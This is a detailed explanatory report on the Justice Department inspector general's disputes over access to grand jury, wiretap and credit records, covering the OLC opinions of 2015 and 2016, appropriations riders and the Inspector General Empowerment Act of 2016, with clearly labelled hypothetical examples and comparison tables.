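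Attorney General Eric Holder and his deputy, James Cole, granted permission every time and promised to keep doing so. Horowitz thanked them but objected to the procedure itself. In his written testimony to the House committee, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2014), he argued that Congress had already given him a right to the records, so nobody needed to order their release. The procedure let department leaders decide what was relevant to a review of their own department. It also took a great deal of time, and future leaders might be less willing to help.

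Representative Darrell Issa also said at the hearing that inspectors who must ask for records reveal what they are looking for. Horowitz agreed that this could undermine an investigation, and added that people under review frequently retired or changed jobs before his office could finish.

Horowitz also complained that OPR, the department's internal ethics office, still received grand jury and wiretap material without objection. OPR had waited longer than the OIG for access during the warrantless surveillance program, but now it got access more easily. Horowitz presumed that the OIG's greater independence was the reason. The workaround supports his explanation because it made access depend on helping the Attorney General. OPR met that condition almost automatically because it worked for the Attorney General, while the OIG had to show that its work would be useful.

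The department had used the Attorney General's formal veto over sensitive inquiries only once since 1988. Holder had never used it against Horowitz. He didn't need to, because the permission procedure gave him control of the same records without requiring him to send Congress a written explanation, as a veto would.

### The department's defence

In a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) argued that Congress's instructions in the IG Act conflicted with those in the three secrecy statutes. The department knew of no occasion when the OIG had asked for such material and not received it. Over the previous year, the FBI had given the OIG nearly 400,000 pages of documents and 136,000 emails, and it had assigned almost a dozen people to the work.

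John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, rejected the FBI's legal argument but defended Holder and Cole. He said they had personally intervened at least half a dozen times to get the records released. Issa thought one intervention should have been enough, and that the need for repeated interventions looked like a pattern of obstruction.

The department's defence is accurate on one point, since Horowitz agreed that he had eventually received what he needed in the earlier reviews. But he was complaining about the delays and about having to ask, and the department's figures address neither complaint. The department could produce a large volume of documents and still leave out the ones his investigators were waiting for.

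The department asked OLC to settle the legal question in 2011, and the federal IGs' joint council sent OLC its views that October. The department withdrew the request in 2012 without getting a formal opinion, and Cole made a new request in May 2014. Horowitz thought the law was clear enough that no opinion was needed, but he didn't object, partly because he hoped for a quick answer in his favor. The wait was better for the FBI than for the OIG, because the permission procedure, which was based on the FBI's legal position, stayed in place.

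### Forty-seven inspectors general write to Congress

By then IGs elsewhere were having similar trouble. On 5 August 2014, forty-seven of them sent Congress the joint letter mentioned earlier. They insisted on "complete, unfiltered, and timely access" to their agencies' records, "without unreasonable administrative burdens", The Washington Times (2014) reported that day. Not all the signers had met obstacles themselves. The letter described the cases of three who had, at the Justice Department, the EPA and the Peace Corps, and the objections they met were quite different.

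All three testified at a hearing in September, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Obstructing Oversight* (2014). The EPA's IG also oversees the Chemical Safety Board, a small agency that investigates industrial accidents. The board had withheld emails from the IG, claiming attorney-client privilege. The EPA's own Office of Homeland Security had denied the IG classified material about threats. The Peace Corps had a more sympathetic case, because Congress had told it to keep reports of sexual assault confidential. In May 2014 it agreed to give its IG the reports, except for details that identified the victims and explicit descriptions of the assaults. Buller, the IG, later said that her investigators still received heavily redacted records.

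The Commerce Department's IG also had trouble getting records in 2015. The IG abandoned an audit of how the department enforced trade agreements because department lawyers said another statute might forbid them to share companies' business information. The lawyers attributed that advice to OLC, which had not yet published its opinion on the Justice Department's IG.

### Congress restricts the department's money

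Congress responded in the appropriations law for fiscal 2015, which President Barack Obama signed on 16 December 2014. Section 218 barred the department from using any of its funds to deny its IG timely access to records. The only exception was for an "express limitation" in section 6(a) of the IG Act, which contains the access clause. The IG also had to report any violation to the appropriations committees within five calendar days. According to the explanatory statement accompanying the law, the purpose was to improve the OIG's access to documents and information.

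Horowitz thought this settled the matter, because section 6(a) contains no limitation for grand jury, wiretap or credit records. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *180 Day Report to Congress on the Impact of Section 218* (2015), the DEA had been withholding an email about its confidential sources since October and unredacted material about its use of subpoenas since November. After Horowitz told the agency's leaders about the new law, they agreed within days to produce both.

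The FBI did not change its practice. In February and March 2015, Horowitz sent the appropriations committees four letters reporting that the bureau had missed his deadlines, mainly because it was still searching emails for protected material. Two of the investigations concerned FBI employees who said the bureau had retaliated against them for whistleblowing, so the FBI's lawyers were deciding which emails investigators could see in inquiries into the bureau's own conduct. In April Horowitz wrote that for the FBI "it is as if Section 218 was never enacted", and reported that the bureau had also begun to withhold information that identified confidential sources and "bulk sensitive counterintelligence information".

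The two agencies probably acted differently because the FBI had invested more in its objection. According to the OIG, the DEA had offered no legitimate legal basis for withholding the subpoena material, and it dropped its objection when Congress took an interest. The FBI had a developed legal theory, and the department's leaders were waiting for OLC to rule on it. Section 218 also named no penalty for an official who ignored it. The OIG later reported that the department had asked Congress to drop the provision from the next year's budget, but that Congress passed a similar one.

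### The procedure of April 2015

On 23 April 2015, Acting Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates introduced a procedure meant to speed up the OIG's access to protected records. The OIG could tell her office at the start of a review that it might need such records, and her office would decide once, for the whole review, whether the review qualified for access. If it did, the FBI and other agencies had to hand over the records without delay.

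The OIG could get grand jury or wiretap material only for a review that was mainly about the department's criminal law enforcement, and credit information only for a review that concerned foreign counterintelligence investigations. Most of the reviews that had led to disputes would probably have qualified, but a routine financial audit or a review mainly about civil litigation would not. An agency that found records protected by some other statute had to notify the OIG and send a copy to Yates's office, which would decide what to do.

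This was an improvement, because one decision at the start could replace months of page-by-page screening. In his reply of 20 May, Horowitz agreed that records might arrive faster, but objected that he still needed permission. He also worried that the instruction on other statutes might encourage agencies to raise new objections, and that finding the records those statutes covered would require the same screening that Yates wanted to end.

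Horowitz also noticed that Yates had consulted OLC before issuing the procedure. He took this as a sign that OLC already believed the law limited his access, and asked OLC to say so promptly so that he could take the matter to Congress. OLC issued its opinion on 20 July, fourteen months after Cole's request, and agreed with the FBI that the IG Act did not override the three statutes.

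## The Justice Department's legal opinion of July 2015

OLC dated its opinion 20 July 2015 and published it three days later. It ruled against Horowitz on the legal principle, holding that an inspector general's right to "all records" gives way to the laws that protect wiretap, grand jury and credit records. But it also found that those laws contain exceptions wide enough to let the department give the OIG such records in "most, but not all" of the situations in which it might ask for them.

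When two statutes seem to conflict, courts first try to read them so that both can apply, and ask which one prevails only if that fails. OLC followed the same order, so it began with the exceptions in the secrecy laws. It answered only Deputy Attorney General Cole's question of whether the department may lawfully hand over the records. It left open whether the department could withhold records it was free to disclose.

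### When the secrecy laws allow disclosure

Title III lets one "investigative or law enforcement officer" disclose the contents of a wiretap to another when doing so is appropriate to either officer's official duties. OLC had accepted in 1990 that the OIG's agents are such officers, so the dispute was over the meaning of "official duties". The OIG said that every department official has a duty to cooperate with its reviews, which would mean that any OIG request qualified. OLC disagreed. It had concluded in 2000 that the phrase covers only duties related to law enforcement, since otherwise a lawyer with both criminal and civil cases could use wiretaps in a civil suit.

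OLC read "law enforcement" broadly. It reasoned that supervision is part of law enforcement, because a policy forbidding a tactic can affect many investigations at once, and that the OIG's reviews help the department's leaders supervise. It therefore concluded that any officer who lawfully holds wiretap material may give it to the OIG for a review of how the department prevents, investigates or prosecutes crime, or for an investigation of an employee if that investigation has a reasonable prospect of uncovering a crime. The three reviews behind the original request for an opinion (Fast and Furious, the detention of material witnesses, and national security letters) all qualified. On OLC's reading, Title III had never required the FBI to withhold wiretap material from the material witness review.

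Grand jury material is harder to get. One exception in Rule 6(e) lets an "attorney for the government" receive it for use in that attorney's own duties. OLC had advised in 1984 that lawyers in OPR, the department's internal ethics office, could "probably" use this exception, and the OIG wanted the same treatment for its lawyers. OLC refused because it read the phrase to mean lawyers who can at least be assigned to prosecute. In its view, OIG lawyers cannot be, because the IG Act forbids the Attorney General to give an IG any of the department's operating work, and prosecution is a central part of that work. The OIG had also cited one-page court orders from the 1990s that accepted its lawyers under this exception, but OLC gave them little weight because they did not analyze the phrase.

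This gives a legal reason for the contrast that Horowitz had complained about. OPR's lawyers work for the Attorney General, who could in theory send them to prosecute a case. The OIG's lawyers can't prosecute, because Congress wanted IGs to be independent of the operations they review, so the OIG couldn't use the easier route to the records.

That left the exception used in the 2011 workaround, which covers staff whom a government attorney "considers necessary" to help enforce federal criminal law. OLC took "necessary" to mean useful, and again counted supervision as enforcement. The attorney must still actually decide whether the particular recipient is necessary, and must give the court the names of everyone who receives the material. The OIG can't make this decision for itself. For a review of a whole program, the attorney who makes it is normally one of the department's leaders.

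Section 626 forbids the FBI to share credit records outside the bureau, except with other federal agencies when this is necessary to approve or conduct a foreign counterintelligence investigation. Another exception covers military investigators. The OIG argued that the ban did not apply to it because it was part of the same agency as the FBI. OLC disagreed because Congress had written "Federal Bureau of Investigation", not "Department of Justice". But OLC again counted supervision as part of approving or conducting an investigation, so the FBI may give the OIG these records for a review of how the department approves and runs foreign counterintelligence investigations.

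Some of the OIG's work falls outside all of these exceptions because its connection with criminal law enforcement or counterintelligence is too remote. OLC's main example was the routine financial audit. OLC also doubted that the OIG could receive wiretap material for a review of record-keeping or of the department's civil litigation, and it ruled out grand jury material for reviews that mainly concern civil recovery, such as helping the department recover money from a contractor. OLC granted that good accounts help an agency enforce the law, but did not think that checking them amounts to evaluating law enforcement.

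### The same transcripts, requested twice

Suppose FBI agents tap a drug dealer's phone, and a grand jury later hears evidence in the case. The OIG then reviews whether agents in such cases hide their informants' crimes from prosecutors, and asks for the wiretap transcripts and grand jury testimony.

Because the review is about how the department investigates crime, an agent who holds the transcripts may give them directly to the OIG. Getting the testimony takes longer, because a department leader, such as the Deputy Attorney General, has to decide that the review would help her supervise criminal investigations, and the department has to send the court the inspectors' names. She has little reason to refuse, so the OIG gets both sets of records.

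A year later, an OIG auditor reviews the same office's spending. The agents claimed overtime for listening to the dealer's calls, and the auditor wants the transcripts to check whether the work matches the hours. Nobody suspects fraud, so under OLC's test, the review is a routine financial audit. The agent who handed over the transcripts last year must now refuse or risk discipline and a lawsuit.

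If the auditor had evidence that agents were inventing hours, the audit could become an investigation of a possible crime, and the OIG could regain access to the transcripts. But the auditor may need the transcripts to find that evidence. Because routine audits are meant partly to catch problems that nobody has reported, OLC's limit is unfortunate, even if it denies access in only a small share of the OIG's work.

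### Why "all records" was not enough

OLC had to decide which law prevails when no exception covers a request. It relied on two canons, which are rules of thumb courts use to interpret statutes.

The first canon is the clear-statement rule. In *Illinois v. Abbott & Associates* (1983), state officials sought grand jury records for an antitrust case under a statute that entitled them to federal investigative files "to the extent permitted by law". The Supreme Court ruled against them, mainly because of that phrase, but added that it would not infer that Congress had relaxed grand jury secrecy unless Congress affirmatively expressed that intent. In *United States v. Sells Engineering*, decided the same year, the Court held that the Justice Department's civil lawyers could not automatically use grand jury material in civil suits, partly because it found no clear permission in a statute or rule.

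Both cases were about grand juries. In earlier opinions, OLC had extended the rule to wiretaps, tax returns and census answers, reasoning that Congress strictly protects such records and that the privacy at stake is that of private citizens, not the government. In 2015 OLC extended it to credit records for the first time. The support is therefore strongest for grand jury material and weakest for credit records, for which OLC claimed only "a strong argument".

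The other canon is that a specific statute prevails over a general one, whichever came first. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court treated a narrow 1934 law, which gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, as an exception to a broader 1972 law against discrimination in federal employment. It applied the same canon in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), a bankruptcy case. OLC reasoned that the IG Act covers every kind of record an agency has, while the secrecy laws cover narrow classes of records and set conditions for disclosing each. It admitted that the IG Act is arguably just as specific about who receives the records, since it gives them only to IGs.

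Both canons were against the OIG, so it needed a clear statement in the IG Act. OLC did not consider the word "all" to be one. It had already decided in the 1990s that a law giving the Director of Central Intelligence access to "all" national security intelligence did not cover grand jury material. OLC suggested that mentioning the secrecy laws by name, for example, or including the words "notwithstanding any other law" might have been enough, but the IG Act of 1978 did neither.

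The OIG's best argument compared two clauses of the Act. The clause that lets an IG request information from other agencies makes those requests subject to existing statutory restrictions. The clause on the IG's own agency contains no such limit, so the OIG inferred that Congress wanted none. OLC called this argument "plausible" and said that it might prevail in a different context, but a reasonable inference did not meet the requirement for a clear statement from Congress.

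OLC also drew on the Act's legislative history. In 1978 the Senate committee behind the bill wrote that other statutes, such as the Privacy Act, would still limit an IG's access. The House had passed a version that exempted IGs from some of the Privacy Act's limits, but the Senate removed the exemption.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The committee explained that IGs didn't need the exemption because the Privacy Act already lets information move within an agency. So the senators did expect other statutes to apply, but their one example would not stop an IG from seeing the agency's own files. In the same report, the committee told IGs to obey Rule 6(e), which it described as forbidding disclosure even to Congress. That warning makes most sense if the committee expected IGs to hold some grand jury material.

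The OIG's last argument based on the Act was that the Attorney General's 1988 veto power was the only lawful way to withhold records. *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* (von Spakovsky and Seibler, 2015) describes the only time that power was used. An Attorney General delayed an OIG report on claims that US officials had protected drug dealers linked to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, because publishing it would have endangered an informant and an active drug investigation.

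OLC replied that the veto and the secrecy laws protect different things. The Attorney General can use the veto to protect the identity of a confidential source, which the three secrecy laws often do not cover. Title III covers wiretaps even when they come from long-closed cases unrelated to any subject on the veto's list. Congress could therefore have wanted both. This reply seems right, and it leaves the OIG's argument with little force.

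### The reading of section 218

Section 218, the spending restriction of December 2014, let the department refuse its IG records only "in accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the IG Act. OLC considered three possible meanings of that phrase:

- **A limit that appears in section 6(a) or refers to it.** OLC called this a natural reading but rejected it, because the Attorney General's veto is in a different section and does not mention section 6(a). Congress would have suspended the veto without saying so.
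- **A limit that expressly concerns disclosure to the IG.** The OIG favored this reading. It would preserve the veto but not the three secrecy laws, none of which restricts an IG by name.
- **Any explicit ban on disclosure that overrides section 6(a) when properly interpreted.** OLC chose this reading, under which all three secrecy laws still apply.

OLC conceded that the OIG's reading was plausible and fit the events around the law's passage. But it reasoned that because the phrase could bear either meaning, it was not a clear statement. OLC added that courts are especially reluctant to find that a spending law has repealed another law. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), for example, the Supreme Court held that continued funding for a dam did not override the Endangered Species Act.

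OLC read section 218 as still having some effect. The section required the department to be timely. It named no penalty, but spending money in violation of it would also violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which makes knowing and willful violations a crime.

The opinion is least convincing on section 218. Several months before Congress passed it, Horowitz had told a Senate appropriations subcommittee that the department was denying him direct access to these three kinds of records. If OLC was right, Congress responded with a law that gave him no more access to them when the secrecy laws barred disclosure. It is hard to believe that the drafters intended this. OLC answers that courts require a clear statement so that nobody has to guess what drafters intended, and the drafters of section 218 had not mentioned any of the three laws.

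### Legal error or bad policy

Horowitz objected the day the opinion came out. According to Fox Business' *Justice Department inspector general criticizes legal opinion on access to documents*, he said his office would now need permission to obtain certain records, and that such obstacles delay reports and keep the public from learning about misconduct. A department spokeswoman, Emily Pierce, replied that the department also believed his office should have access.

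In a letter to Congress on 3 August, the federal IGs' joint council complained that only the Justice Department could decide whether its IG's access was warranted, so the agency under review controlled what its reviewer could see (CIGIE, 2015). The Project On Government Oversight's *All Means All* describes a Senate hearing at which nearly all the witnesses agreed that OLC was wrong. Horowitz told Senator Thom Tillis that the opinion could also frighten whistleblowers, because employees who are not lawyers would wonder whether they could still bring information to an IG without retaliation.

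Most of these objections are about policy. Even if they are all correct, OLC could still have read the statutes properly, in which case only Congress could fix the problem. OLC made the same distinction when it wrote that it was not deciding what access the OIG ought to have. That fairly describes a legal office's job, but because OLC's opinions bind the executive branch and an IG can't realistically sue, its legal answer also settled the policy until Congress acted.

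Von Spakovsky and Seibler, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that OLC had made a legal error. They cited the dictionary definition of "all" as the whole amount. They noted, as the OIG had, that Congress placed limits on an IG's requests to other agencies but not on requests to the IG's own agency. They added that IGs must review every department program, including how the department handles confidential information, and cannot do so without seeing that information. They also quoted John Conyers, who had voted for the IG Act in 1978 and insisted that Congress meant what it said, and Bob Goodlatte, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, who called such limits contrary to congressional intent.

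The dictionary argument doesn't settle the dispute, because OLC agreed that "all", read literally, covers every record. The dispute was about whether a broad word is enough to override a narrow law. Conyers's recollection is also weak evidence, because courts give little weight to what a legislator remembers about a vote 37 years later.

Von Spakovsky and Seibler also overstate what OLC decided. They write that it allowed officials to withhold information "at their discretion" and to evade investigation by citing one of the three laws. But OLC said officials may give the OIG wiretap material for any investigation of suspected crimes by employees and any review of how the department enforces criminal law. Their worry about other secrecy laws is more justified, because OLC took no position on those laws but described a test that some of them could pass. Kathy Buller, the Peace Corps IG, called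 the opinion "an invitation for agencies to unilaterally decide" what to release. The Commerce Department audit that stopped over companies' business information suggests she had reason to worry.

They see the opinion as part of a long hostility to inspectors general. In 1977 OLC objected that the IG bill would be unconstitutional unless it clearly placed IGs under the agency head's supervision and the President's control. That history may have made OLC more receptive to the FBI's argument, but hostility fits poorly with the first half of the opinion, where OLC stretched the exceptions in the OIG's favor.

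A better legal objection is that the reasons for the rule in *Sells* are weaker for an IG, so a less explicit statement from Congress should arguably be enough. The Supreme Court decided *Sells* as it did because civil lawyers might use grand jury material against the people the jury had investigated, which could frighten witnesses and tempt prosecutors to misuse the jury. Those dangers hardly arise with an IG, who investigates the government's own employees. OLC made this point when it explained why *Sells* did not stop it from reading the Rule 6(e) exception broadly, but did not return to it when it used *Sells* to demand a clear statement from Congress.

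OLC could answer that the rule protects Congress's choices about secrecy, no matter who requests the records. It could add that the officials in *Abbott* who wanted records for law enforcement also lost. On balance, OLC's reading of the 1978 Act is defensible, though a court might well have disagreed. Its reading of section 218 is harder to defend.

### The memorandum of 27 July

A week after the date of the opinion, Sally Yates, now Deputy Attorney General, replaced her April procedure with the Department of Justice's *Updated Procedures Regarding Document Requests from the Office of the Inspector General* (2015). Her office had previously decided whether each review qualified for the records. The new procedure allowed any investigative or law enforcement officer to give the OIG wiretap material directly for a qualifying review, and any FBI employee to do the same with credit records. The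 agency had to work with the OIG to decide whether a review qualified for credit records, and had to consult Yates's office only if they could not agree.

A government attorney still had to authorize the disclosure of grand jury material to the OIG. Whoever handed it over had to remind the inspectors of their duty of secrecy. The OIG then had to give the attorney's office a list of everyone who would have access, so that the department could send the names to the court.

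The opinion that Horowitz denounced led to a simpler procedure for wiretap and credit records than the one before it. Agencies still had to confirm that the OIG could have the records, but Yates also told them that its requests were "of the highest priority" and that they must produce the records without delay after confirming this. Routine audits were still excluded.

### What a clear statement looks like

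After the opinion, Congress tried again in the fiscal 2016 appropriations law, enacted on 18 December 2015. The new restriction, section 540, had the same purpose as section 218 but different wording.

| | Section 218 (fiscal 2015) | Section 540 (fiscal 2016) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors general covered | The Justice Department's | All those whom the same appropriations act funds |
| When an agency may refuse | "In accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the IG Act | Only under a law that "expressly refers to the Inspector General and expressly limits" the IG's access |
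| Conflicts with other laws | Not mentioned | No refusal "under any provision of law", apart from that one exception |
| Duties of the IG | Report violations within five calendar days | The same, and obey the legal limits on disclosing what the IG receives |

In March 2016 the department asked OLC what the new wording meant, and this time OLC took only seven weeks to answer. In the Department of Justice's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016), dated 27 April, it concluded that for the rest of the fiscal year the department "may (and must)" disregard all three secrecy laws when it gives records to the OIG.

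OLC gave three reasons for treating section 540 as a clear statement. It found no plausible reading that would let the department keep withholding records under the secrecy laws. Congress had also expressly addressed conflicts between statutes by writing "under any provision of law", which works much like "notwithstanding any other law". Finally, Congress had allowed one narrow exception, which implied that there were no others.

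The exception also resolved OLC's concern about section 218. The Attorney General's veto still applies because it names the Inspector General and limits what the IG may do. Rule 6(e) and section 626 do not mention inspectors general. Title III mentions them once, in a provision that requires an agency head to notify the IG after deciding not to discipline someone for a violation, and that provision does not limit the IG's access.

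The Department of Justice opinion of 2016 explains that a spending restriction can give access to a file because even refusing a request costs a little money. An official who withholds a record does so on paid time, using a computer and electricity that the appropriations act funds. If that official's salary came from an earlier year's money, the OIG could take its request to a supervisor whose salary did not.

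Under section 540, the auditor who was checking overtime would have received the wiretap transcripts. Senators and IGs had not persuaded OLC to abandon its view of the 1978 Act. OLC applied the same canons of interpretation as before, and section 540's wording met them. This supports OLC's claim that it had been interpreting statutes rather than defending the FBI, although Congress had by then left it very little room to reach a different conclusion.

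The restriction covered only money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2016. OLC did not decide what rules would apply after that date to records the OIG had already received. Later in 2016, Congress put similar wording into the IG Act.

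## The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016

The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* made the approach of section 540 permanent and applied it to every IG under the IG Act. President Obama signed it on 16 December 2016. Section 5 overrides the secrecy laws that OLC had relied on in 2015. Section 6, which people often overlook, lets several agency heads keep particular records from their IGs. Under these two sections, most decisions about refusing an IG rest with a few senior officials, who must give reasons, and no longer with agency lawyers.

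### The new access clause

Before the Act, the clause authorized an IG "to have access to all records", in the wording preserved in the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General; information and assistance from Federal agencies*. Section 5 changed this to "timely access". Horowitz's main complaint about the FBI had been delay, and the Justice Department could answer that he eventually got what he asked for. Under the new wording, an agency can break the law by producing a record a year late, even if it never refused the request. But Congress did not say how many days "timely" means, so an IG and an agency can still disagree about whether access was timely.

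The larger change is that an IG now has access "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exception is a provision enacted by Congress that expressly refers to the IG and limits the IG's right of access. Title III doesn't qualify because it mentions inspectors general but doesn't limit what they may see. Most of the confidentiality laws that agencies had cited since 2010 don't qualify either, since they never mention inspectors general.

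The exception covers only laws "enacted by Congress", so an agency can't create one by writing a regulation or signing a non-disclosure agreement. The Act is less clear about attorney-client privilege. The Project On Government Oversight had asked Congress to specify that an agency doesn't give up the privilege by showing a document to its IG, but the Act contains no such provision, which leaves agency lawyers with a reason to hesitate before sharing privileged documents.

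Section 5 also provides that nothing in the access section authorizes an IG to "publicly disclose information otherwise prohibited from disclosure by law", so an IG who receives a secret record must keep it secret. Congress repeated this rule in two other places because the Act requires IGs to post their recommendations online within three days of sending the final version to the agency head. The rule covers disclosure to the public and doesn't mention Congress. Other laws therefore govern what an IG may tell a congressional committee.

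The new clause also protects the people who hand over records. CIGIE, the federal IGs' joint council, said in *Congress Passes the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016) that the Act removed any doubt about whether agencies and whistleblowers may legally give IGs sensitive information. After the 2015 opinion, Horowitz had worried that employees would be afraid to share such information.

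The clause has changed little since. In 2022 Congress moved the IG Act into title 5 of the U.S. Code, where the clause is now section 406(a)(1). The text in *Authority of Inspector General* has "this chapter" where the 2016 version had "this Act".

### Classified information

The clause's effect on the read-in barrier is less clear. The rules on clearances and need to know come mainly from executive orders and agency instructions, not statutes, so the clause, read literally, overrides them.

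Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the Senate version of the bill, disagreed with that reading. In December 2015, he told the Senate that presidents issue the orders on classified information under their constitutional authority, and that the bill "does not attempt to limit that constitutional authority at all", according to the Congressional Record. He was speaking about an earlier version, but he later said that the agreement he made that month was the basis for the Act's access provisions, so an agency can cite his statement to support its refusal to read in an inspector.

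His statement may not help the agency much. Courts give more weight to a statute's words than to a senator's speech, and Grassley was describing the President's own authority. A program manager who never submits an inspector's nomination is not obviously exercising that authority. The Act is probably best read as leaving the President free to argue that the Constitution lets him refuse, but not letting a lower official refuse just because an agency instruction says so. The Department of Homeland Security's refusals in 2025 and 2026 made this a practical question.

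### The separate route to grand jury material

Congress treated grand jury material differently. A request from any IG outside the Justice Department goes through the agency head to the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide and must grant it unless access would be likely to:

- interfere with an ongoing criminal investigation or prosecution;
- interfere with an undercover operation;
- reveal the identity of a confidential source, including a protected witness;
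- pose a serious threat to national security; or
- significantly impair the trade or economic interests of the United States.

Within 30 days of notifying the agency head of a refusal, the Attorney General must send the reasons to the judiciary, intelligence and government oversight committees of both houses.

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency's IG is auditing the agency's payments to a cleanup contractor and wants grand jury testimony that the agency's investigators hold. Under OLC's 2015 reading of Rule 6(e), a government attorney would have had to decide that the auditors' work would help enforce federal criminal law, and an ordinary audit would have failed that test. Under the Act, the purpose of the audit doesn't matter. The Attorney General must approve the request if the case is over and no source is at risk, but can probably refuse it if the contractor's trial is about to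 begin.

A weakness of this route is that the Act does not say what happens if the Attorney General misses the deadline. The request is not granted automatically, and the 30-day period for explaining a refusal starts only after a refusal.

The Justice Department's own IG doesn't have to use this route. This exemption resembles the Obama administration's November 2015 proposal to restore full access for that IG but not for the others. Grassley called that offer "no fix at all". Representative Elijah Cummings, one of the House sponsors, said the grand jury provisions were "painstakingly worked out" with comments from the department and the IGs, according to the Congressional Record's *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016).

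An earlier version of the bill provided that the Justice Department's IG "shall have access" to grand jury material. The final text only exempts that IG from the Attorney General's procedure, so that IG's right of access depends on the general words "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Those words are probably enough, since OLC had concluded in April 2016 that similar words in section 540 overrode Rule 6(e). The bill summary in LegiScan's *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016) also describes this IG's access as automatic.

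### The wider vetoes

Some agency heads could already stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that required certain kinds of sensitive information. Section 6 added the words "from accessing information" to the provisions that give them this power over the IGs of Defense, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security and several defense intelligence agencies. These agency heads can now let an inquiry continue but withhold a particular file.

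The kinds of information vary somewhat by department. The Justice Department's list, in the U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice*, includes civil cases, confidential sources, and intelligence or counterintelligence matters, as well as the criminal cases and undercover operations mentioned earlier.

Section 6 also created a veto at the Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Energy may keep three kinds of information from the department's IG:

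- Restricted Data, the legal term for secrets about the design of nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material.
- Nuclear safeguards information, which concerns the protection of nuclear facilities and material.
- Intelligence and counterintelligence.

To block the IG's access, the Secretary must decide that doing so is necessary to protect national security or to prevent significant harm to national security interests, and must give the IG written reasons within seven days. The IG then has 30 days to send a statement to Congress. The Secretary doesn't have to write to Congress, so the committees first hear about the refusal from the IG. The veto is now in section 421 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code.

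The table gives one invented request for each department or group of agencies with a veto, and one for Commerce, which has no veto. The secrecy laws in the third column are assumed not to name the IG.

| Agency, and current section of title 5 | Request | Refusal that the Act ended | Refusal that the Act added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice (413) | Wiretap transcripts, to check agents' overtime | Title III forbids disclosure for a routine audit | The Attorney General withholds transcripts from an open case |
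| Defense (408) | Medical files of troops hurt on a secret mission, to check their care | A medical privacy law forbids it | The Secretary withholds files that reveal operational plans |
| Treasury (412) | A bank's confidential records, to check a sanctions decision | A financial privacy law forbids it | The Secretary withholds records that reveal intelligence |
| Homeland Security (417) | An informant's immigration file, to check payments to him | An immigration confidentiality law forbids it | The Secretary withholds the file to protect the informant's identity |
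| Listed defense intelligence agencies (415) | Credit reports from a spy case, to check how staff used them | A credit privacy law forbids it | The Secretary of Defense withholds them on national security grounds |
| Energy (421) | Warhead design records, to find out why a program is late | The Atomic Energy Act limits disclosure | The Secretary withholds them as Restricted Data |
| Commerce (none) | Companies' business information, to audit the enforcement of trade agreements | A business confidentiality law forbids it | None |

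The Commerce IG is in the strongest position, because nobody at that department has a veto. The Energy IG's position is mixed. Before 2016 the Secretary had no veto, but after OLC's opinion, department lawyers could have argued that the Atomic Energy Act prevailed over the IG's right to "all records". The Secretary now has a veto, but must sign a written explanation for using it.

In the other departments, the new power to withhold a file is milder than the power their heads already had to stop a whole inquiry, because an auditor denied one file can still finish the rest of the audit. But department heads may be more tempted to use the milder power, since withholding a single file is less conspicuous and easier to defend.

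### Why Congress widened the vetoes

The change at Defense was fairly clearly a response to objections in the Senate. In September 2015, Grassley and his cosponsors tried to pass their bill, S. 579, by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Members of the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees then objected to guaranteeing IGs unchecked access to certain national security information. Grassley agreed to let the Secretary of Defense restrict access to information as well as stop a review, but kept the requirement to notify Congress. He told the Senate that he had made the concessions so the bill could pass, although he knew of no case in which an IG had mishandled classified information.

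Congress may also have had a technical reason to mention access to records in the vetoes. The old ones covered audits, investigations and subpoenas but didn't mention access. Since the new clause overrode every law that didn't expressly limit an IG's access, an IG could have argued that the old vetoes no longer applied to individual files. OLC had rejected a similar argument about the Attorney General's veto in April 2016, but the added wording settled the question in the statute.

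Grassley said the change would "clarify" the Secretary of Defense's existing power. Senator Ron Johnson, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, told colleagues that it "actually enhances" agency heads' powers. Johnson's description is more accurate, especially for the Energy Department, which had no veto before the change. Neither senator explained in the floor debates why the Secretary of Energy needed one.

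Even after the concessions, Senator Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, blocked the bill on 15 December 2015. He said that other senators were concerned, but did not name them or explain the objection.

A year later Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, blocked the bill again. His exchange with Grassley appears in the Congressional Record under the title of an unrelated bill, *Tsunami Warning, Education, and Research Act of 2015* (2016). McCain complained that the Defense Department had no exemption from the "timely access" requirement and that it was unclear whether the department's existing exemptions would apply. Grassley answered that the Secretary's veto was broad, that the bill made the veto even clearer, and that McCain had accepted this wording the year before.

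McCain also objected to two provisions on IGs' independence. One would have put IGs under the "nominal" instead of the "general" supervision of the agency head. The other would have limited the President's power to place an IG on leave for more than 14 days, which McCain thought was probably unconstitutional.

The two senators' staffs reached a compromise within days. In the Congressional Record's *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016), Grassley explained that they had removed provisions on leave and on some reporting requirements but kept those on access to records. McCain's objections thus left IGs with less protection from their superiors than the earlier bill offered. The final text also omits the word "nominal." The House sponsors introduced the compromise as H.R. 6450, which the House passed on 8 December and the Senate on 9 December.

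### The House bill and the power to compel testimony

The House had already passed its own version, H.R. 2395, in June 2016. That bill, the U.S. Congress' earlier *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016), had almost the same access clause but differed in several other ways.

| | House bill (H.R. 2395) | Enacted text (H.R. 6450) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand jury material for the Justice Department's IG | Express right of access | Exemption from the Attorney General's procedure |
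| Committees that receive reasons for a grand jury refusal | Oversight and judiciary committees | The same, plus the intelligence committees |
| Agency heads' vetoes | No change | Extended to individual records, with a new one at Energy |
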